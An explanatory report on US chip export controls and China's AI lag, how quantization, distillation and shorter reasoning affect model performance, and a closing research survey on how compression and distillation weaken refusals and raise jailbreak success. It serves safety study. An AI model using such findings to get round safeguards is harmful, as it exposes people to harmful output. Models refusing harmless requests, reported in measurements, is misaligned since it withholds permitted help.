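The formula fits another pair of models much worse. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later and scored only two points lower. Companies evidently differ a lot in how well they use their chips. Distillation may also have helped Chinese developers, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model. The formula can show why the lag is months rather than years, but it isn't precise enough to show how many of those months are due to chips.

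### How much of the lag do the controls cause?

There is no good baseline for judging how the controls affected the lag. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it can't show whether the lag grew when they began. The shortening lag on cyber tasks doesn't prove that the controls failed, since Chinese developers might have caught up faster without them.

The controls were also slow to reduce what developers could use. The H800 stayed on sale in China until October 2023, and smuggling and renting then gave some developers access to newer chips, apparently including Nvidia's Blackwells. For most of the time that anyone has measured the lag, a well-connected Chinese developer could get enough good chips for a large training run. The lag measured so far is therefore evidence of the effect of leaky controls, and tight controls might have a much larger effect.

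The Chinese government has caused some of the shortage. It has reportedly held up H200s in Hong Kong that would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Because it has limited purchases of better chips too, its refusal of the weaker H20 now seems less likely to have been a negotiating ploy to get them. In December 2025, before those limits, McGuire plausibly argued that it almost certainly was.

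A lack of money would hold Chinese developers back even if they could buy any chips they wanted. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that competition among more than 1,100 language models and a price war may keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030, The Business Times reports. DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free. An unprofitable company can't easily pay for a training run on the scale of Grok 4's.

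But low revenue is partly an effect of having few chips. Moonshot's waiting list for K3 is an example, since a company can't charge for answers it can't produce. McGuire thinks Chinese companies also invested less mainly because they couldn't get the chips to put in data centres. In late 2025 American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected that ratio to reach nine by 2027.

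The high prices of chips on China's unofficial market support McGuire's view, at least for the largest companies, because buyers short of money would not bid so much. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no shopping or advertising business to pay for their research, so they are probably limited more by revenue than by chips.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at cyberattacks. American companies' safeguards block many requests for this kind of work, so anyone copying their models' answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of breaking into computers. If so, the gap comes from missing training data, and more chips would close it only if Moonshot used them to produce that data itself. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

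The best model may also be a poor measure of what a chip shortage does. A developer with few chips can put most of them into one training run, then run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and release models less often. On LiveBench in September, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, even though the best Chinese model was so close to the leader. Even the largest Chinese training runs seem to need only a small share of the country's chips, so China could lose many chips and still produce one excellent model. If a shortage mainly has these effects, a lag based on the best model will underestimate how much export controls reduce the number of experiments and users. Fewer experiments should also slow progress eventually, though many other things will have changed by then.

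### The arguments for and against the controls

McGuire supports the controls because he thinks American developers lead only through having more computing power. He says China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, research ideas, applications and electricity, and that selling it 3 million H200s in a year would give away America's one advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, also hold that the controls preserve an American lead. To those who point to DeepSeek's efficiency, Amodei replies that efficient methods make chips more valuable, because a developer with more chips gets more out of each new idea. DeepSeek and Moonshot have indeed used their efficiency gains to train larger models.

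The argument is weakest where it rules out other explanations. American companies also have far more revenue and more experience with very large training runs, and McGuire attributes their greater investment to the controls, although some of it would exist without them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back.

The people who run the affected companies provide better evidence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that money was never the problem and that the bans on advanced chips are. According to McGuire, DeepSeek again named computing power as its main constraint in its December 2025 paper on V3.2. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has also described chip supply as a real constraint. These men have no reason to make American policy look successful, but they may exaggerate a little, because it is more comfortable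 to blame a weaker model on a chip shortage than to admit a lack of ideas.

Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, has argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. Chinese developers who can't buy its chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei income, customers and thousands of engineers finding faults in its software. Once that software works well, the developers have little reason to return to Nvidia, and Huawei can sell the same systems abroad. American companies also lose a market that provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. There are signs of this. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, and cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. Some data centres that bought Nvidia chips to rent to Chinese customers will probably buy fewer next year.

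McGuire answers that Huawei can't make enough chips for China, let alone for export, and that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. Nvidia's remaining losses are therefore smaller than its old share of revenue from China suggests. Beijing's own limits on imports weaken Nvidia's case even more. Selling more freely might not have kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because their government was determined to end that dependence, though the American controls arguably gave it its best reason to do so.

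The two sides are partly talking about different periods. The controls could preserve a lead of several months for the rest of this decade and still leave Nvidia with a stronger competitor in the next one. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how fast AI advances in the next few years. Amodei expects very powerful AI soon, so he thinks a lead of a few months now matters a great deal. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to worry about who will dominate the chip market in 2035.

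### What would settle the question?

The current size of the lag doesn't show whether export controls work. Supporters can say that a short lag would have been no lag without the controls, and critics can say that a policy that produces a long lag now will backfire later. A sudden change in how many chips developers have is more informative, and the chip-rental rule that took effect on 19 November may cause one.

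Moonshot rents most of the chips it trains on and prefers providers outside China. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. The person said chips inside China could not make up for the loss. With that delay, Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might appear around the middle of 2027. By the earlier arithmetic, doubling the time between releases would add three months to a developer's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last.

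Chinese developers are losing access to chips and to American models' answers at the same time, so if they fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the new rule. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November and is late, and the rule could delay it into 2027. But one of Reuters' sources blamed the existing delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had found nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models, and it has tightened its defences since. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says performs like models of two to three trillion. If so, it may need the larger GLM-5.5 less urgently.

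For China as a whole, the effect might be too small to see. Rented chips make up about 37 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. If Chinese developers lost all of them, the American advantage would grow by a factor of 1.6, which the formula converts into two more months of lag. CAISI's last two overall estimates of the lag also differ by two months.

Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be more informative. Better defences against distillation affect any company that relied on American models' answers, but the November rule hurts companies that rent chips abroad much more than those with chips at home. If Moonshot fell several months further behind on tests with unpublished questions while Chinese competitors with their own chips kept pace, that would be strong evidence that chips were the constraint. If both fell behind equally, better defences against distillation would be the likelier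 cause. If neither did, developers would have found other chips, or chips would matter less to the best models than McGuire and Amodei believe. The comparison won't be perfect, because companies also differ in talent and money, but those change more slowly than access to a data centre.

The Chinese government could provide the opposite experiment by letting the H200 chips in Hong Kong into the mainland. If chips are the main constraint, the companies that receive them should move closer to the frontier within about a year, on private tests as well as public ones.

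Nvidia's prediction would gain support if a Chinese developer trained a model near the frontier entirely on Huawei chips, and if Huawei began selling large numbers of them abroad while customers could still choose Nvidia's. Even large exports might not be a result of the controls, since China was trying to build its own chip industry long before October 2022.

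## What does a model lose when it is made to run on cheaper hardware?

Storing a model's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter and usually lowers scores on standard tests by only a point or two. At 3 bits the loss depends heavily on the model, the method and the task, and at 2 bits it is usually large. Chinese models trail American ones because of how their developers built them, but a finished model can also perform worse because the person running it has weaker chips than its developer had. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose how far to reduce the precision of its weights.

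### Four ways to fit a model to weaker chips

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. The software takes a group of weights, often 128, and divides the range from the smallest to the largest into equal steps. With b bits per weight, the size of a step is

s = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, the step between the values a rounded weight can take is 0.006 at 8 bits, 0.1 at 4 bits, 0.21 at 3 and 0.5 at 2. Removing a bit slightly more than doubles the possible rounding error. Two common methods reduce the effect of these errors by running sample text through the model. GPTQ rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the errors, while AWQ protects the weights that affect the output most.

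A developer can instead use distillation to train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as single weights, whole layers or, in a mixture of experts, the experts that the router rarely picks. Removing scattered weights saves little, because chips can skip zeros only when the zeros follow a regular pattern. A developer can also lower the model's reasoning effort.

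| Method | Memory for weights | Data read per token | Arithmetic per token | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Less | Less | Often the same | Same or more |
| Smaller distilled model | Less | Less | Less | Varies |
| Removing whole layers | Less | Less | Less | Varies |
| Removing rarely used experts | Less | About the same | About the same | Varies |
| Lower reasoning effort | Same | Slightly less | Slightly less | Fewer |

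Quantization often saves no arithmetic because the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. It is still particularly popular because it shrinks a model a great deal with little loss in performance, according to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Recent experiments cover quantization much better than pruning.

### What fits in memory

The memory a model's weights need, in GB, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB at 16 bits, which would fill 25 H100s. At 4 bits it needs 500 GB and fits in a server of eight H100s, with 140 GB left for conversations. Some parts of a model usually keep more bits, though. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model released at 4 bits, takes up 594 GB, which would leave 46 GB free on the same server.

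Nvidia's RTX 5090, its top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory. At exactly 4 bits per parameter that would hold 64 billion parameters, but the software also has to store a step size and starting point for each group of parameters, which lowers the limit to about 60 billion. The card must also hold a cache of the conversation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache for 128,000 tokens would by itself be too big for the card. The models people run on such cards are therefore much smaller. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, in conversations of up to 64,000 tokens.

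The largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, already come with most of their weights at 4 bits, so the easy compression is done and anyone who wants a smaller file has to go lower. Even at 2 bits, K3 would take up 700 GB, which is too much for eight H100s.

Compressing a model into a smaller file also lets it generate text faster, because the chip reads fewer bytes for each token, but the gain in speed is not proportional to the reduction in size. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to files of 10.1, 8.4 and 6.8 GB. The original takes up 55.6 GB, including some parts that the compressed files leave out. The 6.8 GB version is a third smaller than the 10.1 GB version, but on a workstation card it ran only a quarter faster, at 112 tokens a second compared with 89.

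### How much is lost at 4, 3 and 2 bits?

Liu and colleagues quantized four reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming, from whichever of GPTQ and AWQ scored higher.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
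| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

Every model lost less than 2 points at 4 bits, but at 3 bits the smallest lost more than 10 and the largest about 3. The models lost more on hard problems than on easy ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 10 points at 3 bits, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15. This difference comes from a single pair of models, but it matters if it holds for others, because most leading developers now rely on reinforcement learning.

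Simple questions hide most of the damage. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, gave the same models questions about common sense and academic subjects, harder problems that need reasoning or programming, and tasks that take several rounds of tool use. These are their scores with GPTQ:

| Model | Bits | Common sense and knowledge | Reasoning and programming | Tool use |
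|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 52.1 |
| | 4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 50.9 |
| | 3 | 61.0 | 67.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 55.9 |
| | 4 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 54.1 |
| | 3 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 47.3 |

The tests behind the first two columns of scores had at most 100 questions each, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the small model's loss of 21 points on tool use at 3 bits is much too large to be noise, and anyone who had tested only its knowledge would have missed it. AWQ did worse than GPTQ at 3 bits. Qwen3-4B with AWQ fell from 92 to 41 per cent on a test of basic programming and from 77 to 20 per cent on AIME, but lost only 3 points on the simple questions.

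The choice of sample text makes a large difference to accuracy. When Lian and colleagues guided GPTQ with mathematical reasoning instead of Wikipedia articles, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 3 bits rose from 28 to 65 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the original model. Quantization-aware training, which lets the model adapt to the rounding, reached 68 per cent. A bad result at 3 bits may therefore be due more to the compression method than to the limits of 3-bit precision.

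### Long tasks

Kim's study of Qwen3.8-27B includes some of the longest tasks, the 113 software jobs in DeepSWE, which take an agent about 150 tool calls each on average. An existing 3-bit version of the model scored 96.9 per cent on AIME, a maths test, less than a point below the original, but it completed only 63 per cent as many DeepSWE jobs as the original did. The DeepSWE figure comes from tests by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. Unsloth's own versions completed 90 per cent as many jobs as the original at 4.2 bits per weight, 72 per cent at 2.9, 54 per cent at 2.5 and 32 per cent at 2.3.

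Small errors can add up to losses of this size. Suppose that compression adds a 0.3 per cent chance, at each step, of a mistake that makes the task fail. A model would still succeed 97 per cent as often as before on a ten-step task, but only 64 per cent as often (0.997^150) on a 150-step task. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, so their success rates won't follow this formula exactly.

Kim's own method preserves performance much better. It chooses the rounding to preserve what the original model writes during agent sessions, and gives more bits to the parts of the model where errors do the most harm. The original completed 44 jobs, and Kim's versions completed 47 at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 and 33 at 2. The differences among the original, 3-bit and 2.5-bit versions are within the margin of error. Kim works for the company that publishes these files, tested each job only once, and used a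 different agent program from Unsloth's, so the comparison with other methods is rough. If others confirm the result, a capable software agent will fit on a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, though without room for a very long conversation.

Other studies also find that the steep losses come at or below 3 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested tool use in Polish, found that the performance of three models dropped sharply below 3 bits, and advises never running them as agents below that level. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that at 2 bits, two Qwen3 models often failed to find a workable line of reasoning or to commit to an answer. Kim's result at 2.5 bits suggests that better methods can lower the limit, but even Kim's 2-bit version lost a quarter of the software jobs and nearly 12 points on AIME.

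A compressed agent can also behave differently even when its final score barely changes. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models handle customer service for a telephone company. Compressing Google's Gemma-4-31B to 4 bits lowered its final score only slightly, from 66.7 to 65.4 per cent, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 per cent. The test allows ten failed calls per conversation, so the agent usually had time to recover. When the researchers counted only successes with two failed calls or fewer, the drop in score from compression grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

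Gemma mostly made the same mistakes at 4 bits as at 16 bits, but more often. Qwen-3.6 rarely made them at either precision. Asking the model to diagnose each failed call and try again removed the extra damage from running at 4 bits. An operator who lets an agent retry may therefore notice no difference at 4 bits, but might if the agent makes payments or deletes files, which a retry may not undo.

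Programming agents show a similar shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits in four models. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 17 problems without running any code first. At 4 bits with AWQ, it solved none that way, but the number it solved after running and revising its program rose from 10 to 25, so the total hardly changed. All four models failed most of the problems, which makes a modest loss hard to detect.

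Results for agents also depend on how they are scored. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of models cope when a tool stops working, and found that neither was consistently better. In one case, the 4-bit version scored 17.5 points higher when each version was scored only on the tasks it could do with working tools. Across all tasks, the 8-bit version scored 28.3 points higher, because it could do many more of them when the tools worked.

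### A smaller model, or fewer bits?

Smaller distilled models also lose more on hard tasks than on easy ones. In Liu and colleagues' tests at 16 bits, the model with 32 billion parameters solved 94 per cent of primary-school arithmetic problems and the one with 7 billion solved 91 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they solved 55 and 35 per cent, and the model with 1.5 billion solved 16 per cent.

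For a fixed amount of memory, a large model stored at few bits per weight usually beats a small model stored at higher precision. The 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits takes up about 14.5 GB, roughly the same as the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and it solved 52 per cent of LiveCodeBench. But the larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so it processes long prompts more slowly. A small model makes more sense when speed matters more than memory, or when the large one would have to be reduced to 2 bits to fit.

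### Less room to reason

Lowering the reasoning effort mainly saves time. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, cutting reasoning from 20,000 tokens to 5,000 would reduce the wait from seven minutes to less than two. Shorter reasoning also frees memory for other users sooner. In a test by Lian and colleagues on one busy H100, making the reasoning 10 per cent longer reduced the number of requests served by 15 per cent. Nine in ten users had waited no more than 1,050 seconds, and that limit rose to 1,400 seconds.

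How much accuracy a model loses by writing less varies by model and task. In figures collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 62 per cent on graduate-level science questions at its high setting and 60 per cent at its standard one, a difference of about four questions. V4-Flash, by contrast, needs the extra text to match the larger V4-Pro on many reasoning problems. Asking a model to be brief is an unreliable substitute for a proper setting. When Lian and colleagues told a 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to think, it wrote 16 per cent less on a programming test and kept its score of 90 per cent. Telling it not to restate things cut its text by 30 per cent but lowered its score to 81 per cent.

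Epoch AI's data suggest that a model would lose a lot of capability if it couldn't reason at length. The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while models that don't reason have improved by 6 points a year. These are different models with different training, so the gap doesn't measure how much a single model loses when it reasons less.

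More reasoning can also make answers worse. Liu and colleagues cut reasoning short in some models and prolonged it in others by inserting the word "wait". Accuracy generally rose with length, then fell when the reasoning became too long. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that accuracy fell with longer reasoning on some tasks designed to bring out this effect, but not on ordinary arithmetic tests. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning in a model that answers questions about sound. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised overthinking, the model was most accurate, at 77.1 per cent, when it reasoned for only about 35 to 40 tokens. Reducing reasoning can therefore maintain or even improve accuracy on some tasks, but it usually lowers accuracy on hard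 problems.

Liu and colleagues found that quantized models gain less from longer reasoning than the originals do, so extra reasoning only partly makes up for lost precision. Quantized models may also produce longer reasoning without being asked. In Lian and colleagues' tests, GPTQ lengthened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by an average of 12 per cent at 4 bits and 49 per cent at 3 bits. With AWQ at 3 bits, the model's average reasoning on the basic programming test grew from about 4,700 tokens to 49,600, more than enough to cancel any gain in speed. Liu and colleagues saw such growth at 3 bits but not at 4, so the effect at 4 bits probably depends on the model.

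### How long until frontier performance fits on a gaming card?

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one top gaming graphics card match the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released in July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI's o1, released less than eight months earlier, scored 52. But GPT-5, released eight days after the Qwen model, scored 69.

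Epoch AI repeated the finding at the end of 2025, and there seems to be no newer measurement. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, is less optimistic, and expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as good as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, so Osman's forecast implies that frontier performance would take about two years to reach the card. The forecast is one practitioner's guess, but it concerns the kind of model that now completes long tasks, which Epoch AI's four measures largely leave out.

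Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 97.7 per cent on AIME, where the best models have almost no room to improve, but completed only 44 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of compression. Epoch AI counts models of up to 40 billion parameters as fitting on an RTX 5090, but a model of that size would need 80 GB at 16 bits per parameter and only fits on the card at 6 bits or fewer. The published table doesn't give the number of bits used for each score, so some scores may come from versions too large for the card. Compression to 4 bits would change scores slightly on short questions and could change them more on long tasks, which also need more of the card's memory for the conversation.

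### The same weights on different hosts

Users who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company can't assume they are getting the model its developer tested. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports significant differences between hosts in how well Kimi K2 calls tools. The program checks whether a host's version calls tools in the same situations as Moonshot's own service and whether the calls have the right format. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it has published the program, so customers can run the checks themselves. With a later model, Kimi K2.6, it released a broader version of the program and its own reference scores, including 98.4 per cent on AIME, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

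Some hosts use fewer bits to save memory, but this quantization isn't the only reason a model's performance varies between hosts. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in August 2025 that knowing how many bits a host uses may not be enough to predict how well the model will perform. Developers often publish the weights with loose instructions for a single platform and leave others to work out how to run the model elsewhere. Tool use is especially easy to break because a model learns one exact format for its tool calls during training.

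vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such fault in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Kimi K2's tool calls went wrong because of its chat template, the rules that turn a conversation and a list of tools into the sequence of tokens the model expects. The remedy was an updated template, with no change to the weights or the number of bits. A host still using the old one would have offered a worse agent on exactly the same chips.

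## Do compressed models and models that reason less have weaker safeguards?

Storing a model's weights with 8 bits each barely changes how often it refuses harmful requests. At 4 bits, refusals can become rarer or more common, depending on the compressed file, and at 2 bits they usually become rarer. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning tends to weaken the small model's refusals unless the training examples also include when to refuse. Cutting reasoning short makes some models easier to jailbreak. But differences between developers' models are often larger than any of these effects, and people who download a model's weights can remove most of its refusals.

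Most studies of refusals send a model a fixed set of harmful requests, either plain or with a jailbreak, and count how many it answers. Some test sets are much harder than others, so the rate is useful mainly for comparing the same model before and after a change.

### Why studies of quantization disagree

The early results were fairly reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) found that quantization was generally safer than pruning, and that Llama 2 models kept or improved their fairness scores at 4 bits or more, according to a review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). Another 2024 study found that moderate quantization could make models harder to jailbreak, while extreme quantization made them easier to jailbreak.

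*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3 per cent of the paper's harmful requests before compression and between 17 and 42 per cent after it was compressed to 4 bits, depending on the compression method.

The highest figure, 42.4 per cent for the AWQ method, is only partly due to quantization. Chen and colleagues measured it with altered sampling settings, which change how the model picks each token. With the same settings, the unquantized model answered 25.1 per cent, so quantization added about 17 points.

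The other three methods retrain the model while quantizing it, and the retraining probably weakened the safeguards more than the rounding did. After one of them, LLM-QAT, the model answered 15.1 per cent of harmful requests at 8 bits and 16.9 per cent at 4. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights very little, so if rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit version should have stayed close to 0.3 per cent. The choice of data matters more. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples to guide another of the methods, AQLM, the 4-bit model's rate rose from 18.5 to 77.4 per cent.

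In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In 7 of the 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady. Retraining can't explain these losses, because AWQ and GPTQ don't retrain the model. Refusals fell by over 60 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, just over 20 in the 3-billion-parameter one, and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on home computers, changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model.

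The smallest Llama's quality score rose by 8 points after compression, which rounding alone shouldn't cause. Something else, such as the prompt format, may have differed between the versions, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing them.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 risky questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.4 per cent at full precision and 7.8 per cent when compressed to 4 bits. They found that the compression method that best preserves safety depends on the model. In tests with an automatic judge, a 4-bit method called QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers at 93 per cent but reduced Mistral-7B's from 85 to 76 per cent. Another method, AWQ, reduced Llama's share more than QUIK did and Mistral's less.

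The most convincing explanation for these conflicting results comes from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), which tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B answered 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. In a different test, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-3B answered rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent after quantization. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

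Kaya then changed the original weights by the same amount as quantization does, but in shuffled or random patterns. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals. Reversing every rounding error tended to shift refusals in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors roughly doubled the shift. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, so two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently. Quantizing with AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and quantizing with Q4_K_M didn't shift either model's refusals.

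Small tests can also make safeguards look as if they changed when they didn't. At 8 bits, the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates stayed about the same. Fewer harmful answers don't always mean a better safeguard. Kaya's 4-bit Llama also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks more often, by 5.7 points. The study covers only small models, and one person did all the human labelling, but it separates the size of the rounding errors from their pattern, which earlier audits hadn't done.

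### Below 4 bits

Refusals weaken much more at very low precision. The table combines results from Chen and colleagues for AQLM, from Kharinaev and colleagues, and from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). *Alignment Collapse* reduced the precision of the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. Kharinaev and colleagues used different methods at 4 and 2 bits.

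| Per cent of harmful or risky requests | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, weights: answered | 0.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weights: unsafe answers | 7.4 | – | 7.8 | – | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, cache: not refused | 27.2 | 27.8 | 26.9 | 28.4 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cache: not refused | 34.7 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 23.4 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B, cache: not refused | 48.1 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 83.4 |

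With the cache at 4 bits, all three models refused about as often as before, but which requests they refused could change. DeepSeek-7B answered about 22 of the 166 requests it had previously refused and refused about 15 it had previously answered, so its total number of refusals changed little. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B refused much less often and Llama refused more often.

Tests in English may understate how much quantization weakens safeguards. Al Hakim and colleagues found that it weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Developers usually have less safety training data in other languages, which may make refusals in those languages more fragile even before quantization.

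Safeguards weakened by quantization can be repaired with fairly little computing. Chen and colleagues trained the quantized model to prefer the original's answers to its own, changing only the weights that mattered most for safety. This reduced Llama-2's rate to 1.8 per cent at 4 bits and 12.4 per cent at 2, and took 1.2 hours on a graphics chip. Al Hakim and colleagues instead keep the most important weights at 16 bits and quantize the rest. *Q-realign* (2026) restores safety during quantization. On models trained on partly harmful data, its average harmful score was 7.6 per cent, about 5 points lower than the best alternative. But these repairs only help if whoever compresses the model applies them.

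### When a compressed model tries and fails

A compressed model can also give fewer harmful answers because it has become less competent. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, compressed three reasoning models and sorted their unsuccessful responses into refusals and failed attempts. The unsuccessful responses were usually attempts to help that were wrong or useless, and compression rarely increased refusals.

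The clearest case is the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Quantizing it to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its average harmfulness on one set of jailbreaks from 1.50 to 0.64 on a six-point scale, and lowered its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 75 to 50 per cent. Discarding most of the key-value cache also lowered harmfulness on the other set of jailbreaks, from 3.18 to 1.10 with one method.

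QwQ-32B lost little ability at 4 bits, and its harmfulness score on the first set rose from 1.24 to 1.72 with GPTQ. Each set had only 50 prompts and GPT-4o rated the answers, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, a safety test that counts only successful harmful answers can give a good score to a model that bad compression has left too damaged to produce them. If someone later improves the compression method, the harmful answers may return.

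### Do refusals survive distillation?

Distillation adjusts a small model's weights to fit the new examples. If those examples are all solved mathematics problems, none of them reinforces the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the training may weaken it.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether new content or the training process itself causes the loss of safety. It compared training models on ordinary examples with training them on answers they had written themselves. Training on their own answers improved safety at first and reduced it only slightly after more training. The ordinary examples, whose content was new to the models, reduced safety considerably more. Distillation also trains the student on new content, because the examples come from another model.

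Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason only from mathematics and science was less safe than other models of its size. It became clearly safer after they trained it on SafeChain, a 2025 collection of safety examples that include reasoning. The model had failed to refuse harmful requests because its first training examples hadn't taught it to, and it could still learn to do so despite its small size.

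*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) shows that much depends on the final stage of training. It compares three ways of training the same base version of Llama-3.1-8B: on ordinary examples, on examples with added reasoning, and with ORPO, which trains the model to prefer better answers to worse ones.

| Per cent, Llama-3.1-8B | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
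|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary examples | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Examples with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |

Adding reasoning cut successful attacks on StrongREJECT from 34 to 7 per cent, so learning to reason doesn't have to weaken refusals. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that even the best of the three versions refused a third of harmless requests. Google's Gemma-2-9B did better with reasoning in its examples, refusing less than 1 per cent of harmless requests, while attacks on StrongREJECT succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time.

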